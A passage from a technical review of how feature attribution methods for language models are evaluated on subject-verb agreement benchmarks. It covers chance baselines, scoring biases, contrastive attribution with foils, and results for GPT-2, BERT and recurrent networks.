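| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 | 0.457 |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.5 | 0.457 |
| Probes needed (lower is better) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dot product | 0.5 | 0.3 | depends on scale |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.625 | 0.333 | about 0.2 |
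| Per-token accuracy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The choice of score can also change how real methods rank. On GPT-2 small, Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit had a higher MRR than LRP (0.81 against 0.71), but LRP put slightly more of its positive relevance on the subject (0.37 against 0.34).

### What random scores would earn

Suppose that one token out of T is evidence and the ranking is random. The evidence token is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to T. It comes first with probability 1/T, which is the chance level for a top-token hit, and the expected reciprocal rank is

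$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{T}\right) = \frac{H_T}{T}$$

where H_T is called the T-th harmonic number. For five tokens the chance levels are 0.2 and 2.283/5 ≈ 0.457. B's reciprocal rank of 0.5 is therefore barely above chance.

Longer inputs lower both figures. They are 0.09 and 0.27 for 11 tokens, the average length of the GPT-2 inputs in the set that Arras and colleagues built, and 0.03 and 0.13 for 30 tokens, the average for BERT. Arras and colleagues measured a random MRR of 0.36 for GPT-2 and 0.15 for BERT. The GPT-2 figure is well above 0.27 because many of the inputs are much shorter than average and some have more than one evidence token.

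Tokenisation can change the chance level for the same sentence. If a model's tokeniser split "cabinet" into two pieces, the sentence would have six tokens and the chance reciprocal rank would fall from 0.457 to 0.408. If it split "keys" instead, and both pieces counted as evidence, chance would rise to 0.58. A method's score could therefore differ by several points between two models even if it explained both equally well.

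This makes raw scores misleading across models. The decomposition method AttnLRP puts 0.26 of its positive relevance on the subject for the smaller BERT model and 0.32 for GPT-2 small, so it seems to work better on GPT-2. But random scores put 0.04 there for BERT and 0.15 for GPT-2. One simple correction divides the improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

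Here s is the score and c is the chance level. The corrected values are 0.23 for BERT and 0.20 for GPT-2, so the models' order reverses. Arras and colleagues suggest that BERT's lower scores come from different tokenisers and vocabulary sizes, which make its inputs longer. A more direct reason is that BERT also receives the words after the verb.

Very short inputs barely distinguish good attributions from random ones. Yin and Neubig include sentences such as "Jeffrey hasn't criticized Donald", where the text before the verb may be one word. Random scores have an MRR of 0.85 on that set, against 0.49 on the set with distracting nouns, so a method that scores 0.9 on the short sentences is only slightly better than random. The lenient pointing game has the same problem, since any attribution gets a top-two hit on a two-token input.

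In the cue-against-attractor test, a random ranking passes with probability *c*/(*c* + *a*), where *c* is the number of cue nouns and *a* is the number of attractors. With eight cue nouns and two attractors, chance would be 80%. In the newspaper sentences that Ding and Koehn use, chance averages 55% when the model is right and 45% when it is wrong. Their template sentences have one noun in each set, so chance is 50%.

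A baseline that gives every token the same score is less useful than a random one. Abbasi and colleagues use such a baseline, and it works for the dot product. But average precision needs a ranking, which equal scores don't provide, so the result depends on how the program handles ties. With five tokens, one of which is evidence, the baseline gets 0.2 if the program treats the tied tokens as one group, and averages 0.457 if it breaks the ties at random. If the program keeps the tokens in their original order, the baseline gets a perfect score whenever the evidence comes first.

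In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi and colleagues test whether the length of a token's embedding vector indicates its importance. On BLiMP sentences, the lengths score 0.14 on the dot product and 0.35 on average precision, which they describe as high alignment. Their example sentences have about seven or eight tokens, counting the full stop and the start and end markers. With one evidence token among seven, random positive scores that sum to 1 would average 0.14 on the dot product and 0.37 on average precision. If the test sentences are similar to the examples, the embedding lengths may do no better than chance.

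### Rules that ignore the model

Beating random scores shows little about a method when the evidence tends to be in the same place. In the Wikipedia sentences that Poerner and colleagues use, a random choice hits the subject 27% of the time, while always choosing the last word before the verb hits it about 66% of the time. Their own method, LIMSSE, which fits a simple linear model to a network's outputs on short pieces of the text, hits the subject in 62 to 67% of cases. This is well above random choice but no better than the last-word rule, which doesn't use the network at all. Poerner and colleagues themselves say that LIMSSE fails this test.

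Attractors make the last-word rule much less effective, but they can create a different shortcut. Ding and Koehn test a rule that always favours the nearest noun. On their template sentences, it passes 14% of the time when the model is right and 86% of the time when the model is wrong. On their long passages about gendered pronouns, the figures are 0% and 100%. A method that always favoured recent words would therefore seem to explain the model's errors perfectly on those passages. Ding and Koehn report results for right and wrong predictions separately, which is necessary because the same bias can raise one score and lower the other.

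Arras and colleagues compare their methods only with random scores. A baseline that always chooses the first noun would be a useful addition, since it finds "keys" in the running example and avoids every attractor between the subject and the verb. It would fail on sentences where another clause comes before the subject, but its score would show how often position alone gives the right answer.

A rule can also exploit the kind of word that the label marks. Abbasi and colleagues take the output layer of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and apply it at each token's position to measure how strongly that position favours a given word. With the word "plural", the scores match the labelled evidence better than any other method in their comparison, with a dot product of 0.28 and an average precision of 0.50 at the seventh layer. They think this is because the test set consists largely of number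 agreement. But these scores don't depend on which word the model predicts in the sentence, so they can identify words that carry information about number without explaining the prediction, and still get a high alignment score.

### Biases in the scores

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* abandons the dot product, which favours gradient norm because that method's scores are never negative. If a signed method gives the subject 0.6 in one sentence and −0.2 in another, its average is 0.2. Dropping the minus signs would raise the average to 0.4 without improving the method.

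The effect is large in Yin and Neubig's results for the sentences with distracting nouns. Their versions of gradient norm and gradient times input explain the difference between the two verb forms' logits. On GPT-2, gradient norm gets a dot product of 0.41, while gradient times input gets 0.22 and so looks no better than random positive scores, which get 0.23. Yet the two methods' MRRs are nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.63, and both are well above the random 0.49.

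Per-token accuracy has the opposite bias. A method whose scores are always positive classifies every evidence token correctly and every other token incorrectly, so its accuracy equals the share of tokens that are evidence. This explains why the plain gradient in the results of Arras and colleagues gets 0.041 on both BERT models, 0.153 on both GPT-2 models and 0.127 on both Llama 3 models. These values depend on the length of the inputs and would be the same if the gradient ranked the subject last every time.

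An attribution of all zeros scores about 0.96 on BERT and 0.85 on GPT-2, higher than any method that Arras and colleagues tested. The decomposition methods score between 0.23 and 0.45, below the 0.5 expected from random signs. Only gradient times input reaches or slightly exceeds chance, with scores of 0.50 to 0.61. The paper's text credits the plain gradient with the best result, but the numbers in its table belong to gradient times input. Arras and colleagues conclude that the score rests on a bad assumption that every token outside the evidence should have an attribution of zero or below. A word like "to" may slightly favour "are" for reasons unrelated to the subject, and a method that reports this accurately would be penalised.

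Special tokens cause a different problem. Some models receive a marker before the first word, and a method may give that marker a high score. Arras and colleagues saw this in heatmaps of ALTI-Logit on a Llama 3 model, where both the subject and the start marker were prominent. If attribution A included a start marker with a score of 0.7, its reciprocal rank would fall from 1 to 0.5 and its relevance mass from 0.625 to 0.333. The scores of the words would stay the same, and A would still count as a top-two hit.

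Whether to leave out the marker token depends on what the test is for. A user who wants to know which words mattered can ignore the marker, and leaving it out makes models with and without markers easier to compare. But the model's computation may depend on the marker, and without it a decomposition method's scores would no longer add up to the logit. Reporting the results both ways would show how much of a method's low score comes from the marker.

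Scores can also rise depending on which sentences are included. Arras and colleagues score only correct predictions, which leaves out the sentences that were hardest for the model. The excluded sentences differ between models: GPT-2 small gets 91.9% of the sentences right and the larger BERT model gets 97.4%.

In Poerner and colleagues' results, attribution methods score much lower on the excluded cases, the wrong predictions, than on correct ones. There are about 1.4 million correct predictions and about 20,000 wrong ones, so the wrong ones would barely affect a combined average. The best method for each network puts its top score on a noun with the predicted grammatical number 92 to 96% of the time on correct predictions, and 57 to 63% of the time on wrong ones. Some of this drop comes from the sentences themselves, since the rate for a randomly chosen word also falls, from 33% to about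 12%.

Even if the test is restricted to correct predictions, some of them may be lucky guesses. With only two verb forms to choose from, a model that guesses will be right half the time. If all errors came from even guesses, there would be as many lucky correct answers as errors. About 9% of GPT-2 small's correct predictions would then be lucky. The Transformer that Ding and Koehn test is right on only 59% of their template sentences, so by the same calculation about two thirds of its correct answers would be lucky. The true share may be lower, because attractors can mislead a model systematically and so not all real errors are guesses. But when the model does guess, there may be no reason for a faithful attribution to rank the subject first, and it will still score lower for not doing so.

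## Which part of the prediction is being explained

A label that marks the subject as evidence applies only to the choice between the singular and plural forms of a verb. But a language model predicts the next token from tens of thousands of candidates, and a verb's logit reflects its meaning and part of speech as well as its grammatical number. An attribution of that logit therefore mixes the words responsible for all three.

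Ding and Koehn illustrate the problem with the prefix "At the polling station people", which a model might continue with "vote". The subject, "people", makes the verb plural, but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than a verb like "sing". A faithful attribution could therefore give "polling" the highest score and fail the agreement test.

The same thing happens outside agreement. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", and Yin and Neubig found that gradient times input gives the highest score to "from". That score makes sense because "from" rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking" to "crying" or "walking", which fit after "from" equally well.

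### Subtracting the alternative

Yin and Neubig's solution is to explain why the model predicted one token instead of a specific alternative, the foil. In the agreement test, the predicted token, or target, might be "are" and the foil "is". A contrastive attribution explains the target's logit minus the foil's. With $y_t$ for the target and $y_f$ for the foil, the three simple methods become

$$S^*_{GN}(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\,(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)) \rVert_1$$

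$$S^*_{GI}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i}\,(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)) \cdot x_i$$

$$S^*_{E}(x_i) = (q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})) - (q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i}))$$

For "barking", the foil "crying" brings out "dog" as a reason, and the foil "walking" brings out "stop".

Some invented numbers for "The keys to the cabinet" show what the subtraction does:

| Input | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
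|---|---|---|---|
| Full prefix | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| "to" masked | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "keys" masked | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Erasure on "are" alone gives "to" a score of 8.0 − 4.0 = 4.0 and "keys" a score of 8.0 − 6.0 = 2.0, so it ranks the wrong word first. Contrastive erasure gives "to" a score of (8.0 − 4.0) − (5.0 − 1.0) = 0 and "keys" a score of (8.0 − 6.0) − (5.0 − 5.5) = 2.5. With "to" erased, the model still gives "are" about 20 times the probability of "is", compared with only 1.6 times when "keys" is erased.

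Explaining a single logit can also give credit to a word that has no effect on the prediction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a word that raises every logit by 4 doesn't change any probability. Plain erasure would still score that word 4, while the contrastive version would score it 0.

For erasure and gradient times input, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* defines contrastive ALTI-Logit in the same way. Gradient norm differs because it discards signs. If a word's gradient is 3 for "are" and −3 for "is", subtracting the two norms gives 0, but the norm of the difference is 6, which shows that the word affects the choice. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses six methods contrastively. It gives subtraction of scores as the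 general rule, but for gradient norm it subtracts the gradients before taking the norm.

### Logits or probabilities

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unheard Alternative* that the usual subtraction can fail to be contrastive. When the target is far more probable than the foil, subtracting the foil's change in probability has almost no effect. They study which parts of a recording affect how a speech translation model chooses between gendered words. For example, "I am curious" becomes "curioso" or "curiosa" in Italian, depending on the speaker's gender. In their English-to-French data, the heatmaps made with the subtraction had a correlation of 0.93 with the non-contrastive ones.

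They replace the difference with a relative score. It uses the target's share $r$ of the two words' combined probability, where $P_t$ and $P_f$ are the probabilities of the target and the foil:

$$r = \frac{P_t}{P_t + P_f}$$

The relative score is the value of $r$ on the full input minus its value after masking part of the input.

The correlation with the non-contrastive heatmaps then fell to 0.33. To check which score was more specific to gender, Conti and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of the recordings and counted how often the model still produced either form of the word. With the difference score, the model did so in fewer than 20% of cases after they deleted 2%. With the relative score, it still did so in more than 30% of cases after they deleted 20%.

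The invented example shows where the difference goes wrong. The probabilities below are consistent with the logits above:

| Input | P(are) | P(is) | Difference score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prefix | 0.40 | 0.02 | | |
| "to" masked | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.36 | 0 |
| "keys" masked | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The difference in probabilities ranks "to" above "keys" again, even though masking "to" leaves the ratio of "are" to "is" unchanged.

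But this objection applies to subtracting probabilities, not logits. For two single tokens, the share $r$ depends only on the difference between their logits and rises whenever that difference rises, so contrastive erasure on logits ranks tokens in the same order as the relative score. Arras and colleagues explain a difference between logits, so the objection doesn't affect their benchmark.

Using probabilities does make it easier to compare words that span several tokens. Arras and colleagues discard such words. Conti and colleagues multiply the token probabilities to get the probability of the whole word, and include the probability that the word ends there. Without that last factor, the probability of the Italian masculine "professore" would also include that of the feminine "professoressa", which begins with the same letters.

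### The experiment behind the practice

Contrastive attribution became standard in agreement tests after Yin and Neubig's experiment on BLiMP. They used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion, and compared the plain and contrastive versions of the three simple methods with random scores. The paper describes 12 sets of sentence pairs but gives results for 11. Averaging the mean reciprocal ranks over those 11 sets gives:

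| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The contrastive version has the higher average in every case, but most of the gains are small and the results vary a lot between sets. Across three methods, two models and 11 sets, it does better than the plain version in 41 of 66 comparisons. It beats random scores in 44 cases, compared with 31 for the plain version.

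The gains from contrastive explanations tend to be larger when the evidence is further from the predicted word. For pairs like "Katherine can't help herself / himself", where the evidence is about three tokens back, the score for gradient times input on GPT-2 rises from 0.47 to 0.79. For the agreement set with a distracting noun, where the evidence is about four tokens back, it rises from 0.37 to 0.63. But when the evidence comes immediately before the predicted word, as "that" does in "that store", the score falls from 0.98 to 0.60. Yin and Neubig conclude that contrastive explanations are better at capturing decisions that depend on distant context.

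Part of this pattern probably comes from a flaw in the plain method. If gradient times input nearly always gives the last token the highest score, it will do very well whenever that token is the evidence. The sets with an adjective between the determiner and the noun, as in "those lucky guys", support this explanation, because the plain method scores 0.35 on them, which is below chance. Its 0.98 on the adjacent pairs was therefore mostly luck, and the loss from adding a foil is less serious than it looks. The distances also cover a narrow range, from one to four tokens on average.

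Yin and Neubig also tested whether contrastive heatmaps help people predict what a model will do. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two candidate next words, usually with a heatmap. They guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred and said whether the heatmap had helped. Ten of the 20 word pairs, such as "is" and "are", came from BLiMP. The other ten, such as "black" and "green", were words GPT-2 tends to confuse. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 answers. GPT-2 was right on half of the sentences, so students couldn't succeed by always choosing the correct word.

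| Heatmap | Correct guesses | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | |
| Gradient times input, plain | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Each row covers 800 answers, so the contrastive versions led to only 13 and 12 more correct guesses. A statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs put the gain at 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold for significance. The gain in perceived usefulness was clearer, at 6.3 points with a p-value below 0.001. It is also unclear when the heatmaps helped, because in the raw figures the gain came from sentences where GPT-2 was wrong, but in the statistical model it appeared only where GPT-2 was right. The study is reasonable evidence that people like contrastive heatmaps,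 but weak evidence that they learn more from them.

Later benchmarks kept the foil more consistently than the rest of the design. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* kept the foils, the rules for finding evidence and the mean reciprocal rank. Arras and colleagues built new labels but kept the opposite verb form as the foil. Abbasi and colleagues kept the sentence pairs but computed attribution scores for the target token alone. Foils also spread to studies of a model's internal components. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) cites Yin and Neubig when it measures how much each component of Gemma 2B adds to the difference between the logits of "has" and "have".

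### A new output layer for number

Ding and Koehn had tried a different solution a year earlier. They replaced the model's output layer, which gives a logit to every word in the vocabulary, with one that predicts only whether the next verb is singular or plural. They trained this new layer while keeping the rest of the network fixed. For training examples, they ran a part-of-speech tagger on Wikipedia text and took the words before every present-tense verb and every "was" or "were", using the verb's number as the label. They computed attributions for the new layer's prediction, so the meaning of "vote" no longer directly affected the quantity explained. They trained a similar layer on gendered pronouns for their tests with "he" and "she".

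The new layer and the foil are more alike than they seem. Let $h$ be the vector that the network produces at the final position. The original model's choice between "are" and "is" depends on

$$h \cdot (u_{\text{are}} - u_{\text{is}})$$

where the two $u$ vectors are columns of its output matrix. The new layer's choice depends on

$$h \cdot (v_{\text{plural}} - v_{\text{singular}})$$

apart from any constant term. Everything below the output is the same, so the two approaches differ only in which direction of $h$ they explain. The foil's direction is specific to one verb and includes any other differences between "are" and "is". The new layer learns one direction from many verbs, so it needs no foil, and it can handle verbs that take up several tokens.

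Its disadvantage is that the original model may not use that direction. Suppose the vector $h$ after "Few keys to the cabinet" records number twice, once because of "few" and once because of "keys". The original output layer might use only the first record, and the new layer only the second. A faithful attribution of the new layer's prediction would then rank "keys" first and pass the test, although the original model predicted "are" because of "few".

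Ding and Koehn trained the new layer on the correct answers rather than on the original model's choices, which makes a mismatch between the two more likely. Their accuracy figures therefore describe the model with the new layer, and the original might choose differently on the same sentence. Training the layer to imitate the original model's choices would reduce this problem. So would reporting results only for sentences where the two models agree, though they could still agree for different reasons.

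Abbasi and colleagues change the model more directly. Before computing attributions, they hide the target word and fine-tune the model to choose it over the foil. Fine-tuning can alter every layer, so the explanation may reflect what the model learned during that step.

When a model has only a few possible outputs, a foil makes little difference. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared plain and contrastive explanations of text classifiers. On film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative, the two had a correlation above 0.99, as one would expect if evidence for "positive" is also evidence against "negative". Even with five medical professions to choose from, the two kinds of explanation matched human annotations about equally well. The annotators, however, marked about four words per text instead of eight when asked why someone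 was, say, a surgeon rather than a physician. These results are consistent with Yin and Neubig's argument that foils matter because a language model has so many possible outputs.

### Comparing the subject's two scores

A third approach computes the subject's score separately for each verb form. Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) call this the subject attribution task in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*. An attribution passes if the subject gets a higher score for the correct verb form than for the incorrect one. In the invented example, masking "keys" lowers the logit of "are" by 2.0 and raises that of "is" by 0.5. Erasure therefore gives "keys" a score of 2.0 for "are" and −0.5 for "is", so it passes.

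For methods whose contrastive score is a simple subtraction, an attribution passes if the subject's contrastive score is positive. The subject doesn't have to rank first, so an attribution can pass even if "cabinet" scores higher. A random attribution passes half the time, regardless of sentence length.

Kersten and colleagues tested contextual decomposition, a method that splits each of a network's internal vectors into a part due to the chosen word and a part due to everything else. They applied it to an LSTM and to an SHA-RNN, which adds a simple form of attention to an LSTM. The test sentences came from templates in English and Dutch. The English results, averaged over ten sentence types for each number, were as follows:

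| Model | Subject | Correct verb | Subject test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | singular | 73% | 93% |
| LSTM | plural | 93% | 58% |
| SHA-RNN | singular | 85% | 95% |
| SHA-RNN | plural | 92% | 9% |

The SHA-RNN nearly always chose the right verb for plural subjects, but the method nearly always scored those subjects as favouring the singular verb. The method's average pass rate of 52% is about what it would get by always scoring the subject higher for the singular verb. The pattern was weaker in Dutch, where the pass rate for plural subjects ranged from 21% to 66%.

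One possible explanation is that the method is wrong. Another is that the model treats one number as a default, which earlier work had suggested for an LSTM. Kersten and colleagues leave the cause open, and note that their models don't show a bias towards singular verbs in their accuracy. But a model can be accurate on both numbers and still fail this test under a faithful method. Suppose that the difference between the logits of "are" and "is" has these values:

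| Subject | "are" minus "is" | Predicted verb |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 2 | are |
| key | −1 | is |
| keys | 1 | are |

The model picks the right verb for both "key" and "keys", and changing "key" to "keys" moves the difference by 2 towards "are". But replacing the blank with "keys" moves it by 1 towards "is". Erasure measures this second change, so it correctly gives "keys" a contrastive score of −1, and "keys" fails the test.

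The foil specifies the alternative output but not the alternative input. To learn whether the plural form of "keys" made the model predict "are", one should compare the prompt with a version that has "key" instead. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* contrasts both inputs and outputs. It runs a model on two prompts that call for different verb forms, copies internal activations from one run into the other, and measures the change in the difference between the two verbs' logits.

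Conti and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in speech translation. When they deleted the top 5% of features, more than 70% of feminine predictions switched to masculine, counting only cases where the model still produced one of the two forms. The rate of switching from masculine to feminine levelled off at around 30%. They suggest that masculine may be the model's default. If so, there may be nothing in the recording that a faithful explanation could identify as the reason for a masculine prediction.

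### The choice of foil

The foil determines what the attribution explains. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applied this idea to classifiers before Yin and Neubig applied it to language models. In one of its examples, a model identifies someone as a dentist, and the relevant parts of the person's biography depend on whether the alternative is an accountant or a surgeon. In "The keys to the cabinet are", using "were" as the foil would make the attribution explain the choice of tense. "Keys" fits both forms equally well, so a faithful method could give it a score near zero and fail the test.

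The obvious foil for testing agreement is the other form of the same verb, but some BLiMP foils change more than one feature. In "This goose isn't / weren't bothering Edward", the foil changes the tense as well as the number. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves / herself", it changes number and gender. "Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture" is meant to contrast animate with inanimate, but "waitresses" is also plural and "picture" singular. A model could prefer "waitresses" partly because of "some", which the label doesn't count as evidence.

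Small changes to the foil may matter less when its grammatical number stays the same. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for common target words against 10,000 different foils and grouped the foils by how similar their explanations were. When the target was the plural verb "go", one group was mostly singular verbs, such as "causes", "looks" and "needs". This suggests that GPT-2 uses similar evidence to reject many singular verbs, although the "are"/"is" direction may still differ from those for some other verbs.

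A more serious worry is that researchers choose the foil to suit the label. They need to, because a label on the subject is only appropriate if the question is about number. But this means that the contrastive method's better score isn't evidence that it is more faithful. It scores better because its target and foil match the question behind the label. If "to" really did raise the logit of "are", the plain method correctly reported that. To compare the faithfulness of two methods, researchers must at least give them the same target and foil, as Arras and colleagues do.

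Outside grammar tasks, there may be no obvious foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) looks for a better continuation among the model's ten most likely tokens, then among those of a stronger model. If neither list has one, a person supplies it.

Even with a well-chosen foil, a contrastive score misses any cause that the two outputs share. In the first invented example, "to" has a contrastive score of 0. Suppose that the logit of "and" is 6 whether or not "to" is masked. Masking "to" lowers the logit of "are" from 8 to 4, so the model would now continue with "and". "To" doesn't affect the choice between "are" and "is", but without it the model would not produce a verb at all, so the score of 0 would mislead a user who wants to know why "are" appeared.

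The subtraction also combines support for the target with opposition to the foil. "Keys" gets 2.5 because it raises "are" by 2.0 and lowers "is" by 0.5, but a word that only lowered "is" by 2.5 would get the same score. Reporting the two logits separately would distinguish these cases. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of agreement in several languages, reports one measure based on the target's logit alone and another based on the pair. It points out that changing the subject can alter the target's logit even when the verb form stays the same, as in "I walk" and "you walk". A change in that logit alone therefore can't show that the model is making an agreement decision.

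## What the agreement benchmarks have found

Researchers have compared attribution methods on agreement tasks since 2018, first on small recurrent networks and later on Transformers. The studies use different labels and scores, so their figures can't be compared directly. The ranking of methods within each study is more useful, and it depends heavily on the model.

### Small recurrent networks

Poerner and colleagues trained four networks to predict, from the words before a verb, whether it would be singular or plural. One copied the LSTM of Linzen and colleagues, with only 50 numbers for each word and 50 for the network's internal state. The others were a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and a QLSTM and a QGRU, which do much of the work by combining small groups of neighbouring words. The table shows how often each method gave the subject its highest score when the network was right:

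| Method | GRU | QGRU | LSTM | QLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Erasure, blank vector | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Erasure, deletion | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| LIMSSE | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Gradient norm | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
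| Random | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

LRP, short for layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network one layer at a time. Each unit adds up weighted inputs, and LRP divides the unit's credit among them in proportion to what they added:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the credit of unit j, $z_j$ is its total, and $z_i w_{ij}$ is the part of the total that came from input i. If two inputs add 3 and 1 to a unit with a credit of 8, they get credits of 6 and 2. DeepLIFT works similarly, but it explains the difference between the output and the output on a blank input.

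An LSTM also multiplies its signals by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal passes. Poerner and colleagues treated each gate as a fixed weight and gave it no credit, because earlier experiments suggested that LRP works poorly on LSTMs when the gates receive credit. The same choice arises for attention weights in transformers.

LIMSSE performed best in the same paper's topic classification experiment but does poorly here because it fits its linear model to 3,000 random snippets of only one to six words. Such short snippets are enough for topics, because a word like "voltage" suggests electronics in almost any snippet. But whether a noun controls a verb depends on the rest of the sentence. In one example, 13 words, including "return" and "religion", separate the subject "information" from "is". No snippet can contain both "information" and the word just before "is",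 and the network predicts a singular verb after a snippet that ends in "religion". LIMSSE therefore highlights any singular noun.

Gradient norm did worse than chance on the QLSTM (0.19) but far better than chance on the LSTM (0.63). Poerner and colleagues attribute its generally poor results to its lack of a sign. That may be part of the explanation, but gradient norm lacks a sign on every network, so this can't account for the difference between the two scores.

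Erasure worked better when words were replaced with a blank vector than when they were deleted, probably because deletion damages the sentence structure more. When Poerner and colleagues blanked out seven words at a time, the hit rate fell to about 0.64. They recommended LRP and DeepLIFT for tasks like agreement, where the evidence can be far from the prediction.

### Averaging the gradient

In 2021, Ding and Koehn tested much larger language models: an LSTM with 162 million parameters, a QRNN (the same type of network as the QLSTM and QGRU) with 154 million and a Transformer with 247 million. They compared gradient times input, SmoothGrad (30 noisy copies per input) and integrated gradients (100 steps).

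They used newspaper sentences, agreement templates, long passages about people, and gender templates such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because". Either "he" or "she" could follow, so the gender templates test only whether the method scores the noun that matches the model's predicted gender higher than the other noun. The table gives the share of all predictions, right and wrong, that pass the cue-against-attractor test, where chance is about 50%.

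| Model | Method | Newspaper, number | Templates, number | Passages, gender | Templates, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 45% | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| | SmoothGrad | 78% | 95% | 80% | 98% |
| | Integrated gradients | 82% | 89% | 59% | 88% |
| QRNN | Gradient times input | 46% | 51% | 67% | 24% |
| | SmoothGrad | 58% | 71% | 50% | 79% |
| | Integrated gradients | 70% | 80% | 74% | 77% |
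| Transformer | Gradient times input | 55% | 72% | 67% | 78% |
| | SmoothGrad | 84% | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| | Integrated gradients | 73% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

Averaging improved the pass rate in 23 of 24 cases, often by a lot. Ding and Koehn call the improvement consistent, but SmoothGrad did worse than the plain method for the QRNN on the long passages. One of the plain method's figures for that case seems to be a misprint, because its overall rate is given as 66.9%, which is higher than its rates for both right predictions (63.8%) and wrong ones (54.6%). Whichever figure is wrong, the plain method still did better than SmoothGrad, which had a rate of 50.3%.

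SmoothGrad was the best method for the Transformer on all four sets, while integrated gradients was better than SmoothGrad for the QRNN on three of them. SmoothGrad's advantage also depended on multiplying the gradient by the input. When Ding and Koehn used the length of the gradient instead, SmoothGrad scored 59% for the Transformer on newspaper sentences, slightly below the plain gradient's 60%.

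The Transformer's lead over the other networks was largest on the long passages, although all three models predicted the pronoun about equally well. Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients fade as they pass back through hundreds of steps in a recurrent network. A Transformer avoids this because attention connects distant words directly.

They found no simple relationship between model size and how well the methods worked. When they trained a three-layer QRNN to imitate the original four-layer one, the pass rate for integrated gradients on the number templates rose from 80% to 98%. Doing the same with the LSTM and the Transformer barely changed their best results. They also trained small Transformers with two, four or eight layers. On newspaper sentences, integrated gradients tended to work better for deeper models and SmoothGrad for shallower ones, but on the long passages SmoothGrad worked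 about equally well at every depth. Changing the number of attention heads or the width of the layers had no clear effect. They advised testing a method on the exact model one wants to explain.

### Tracing the logit through attention

ALTI-Logit, from *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, starts with what each attention block adds to the logit of "are" at the final position of "The keys to the cabinet". If one treats the attention weights as constants, that amount is a sum with one term for each position. Since the vectors in later layers are mixtures, ALTI-Logit estimates what fraction of each one came from each input token and divides the terms accordingly:

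$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_l \sum_j m^{\,l-1}_{j,s}\; d^{\,l}_j$$

Here $d^{\,l}_j$ is the amount, in logits, that the vector at position j adds through attention in layer l, and $m^{\,l-1}_{j,s}$ is the fraction of that vector that came from token s. The method computes these fractions by measuring how close each position's contribution is to the attention block's output, then multiplying the results across layers. A simpler version, called Logit, skips this step and attributes each term to the token at its position.

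ALTI-Logit divides each vector's credit among the input tokens in fractions that don't depend on what the model predicts. Suppose the vector at "to" contains the plural information from "keys" but otherwise mostly represents "to" itself. ALTI-Logit would then give "keys" only a small share of that vector's credit, even if the plural information is the only part that helps the model predict "are".

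The paper tested GPT-2 in three sizes, along with OPT and BLOOM models of up to 1.1 billion parameters. These are some of the mean reciprocal ranks for GPT-2 small:

| Test set | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP: verb after a distracting noun | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| BLiMP: determiner directly before the noun | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
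| BLiMP: determiner, adjective, noun | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| BLiMP: passive verb and animate noun | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Wikipedia, one attractor | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
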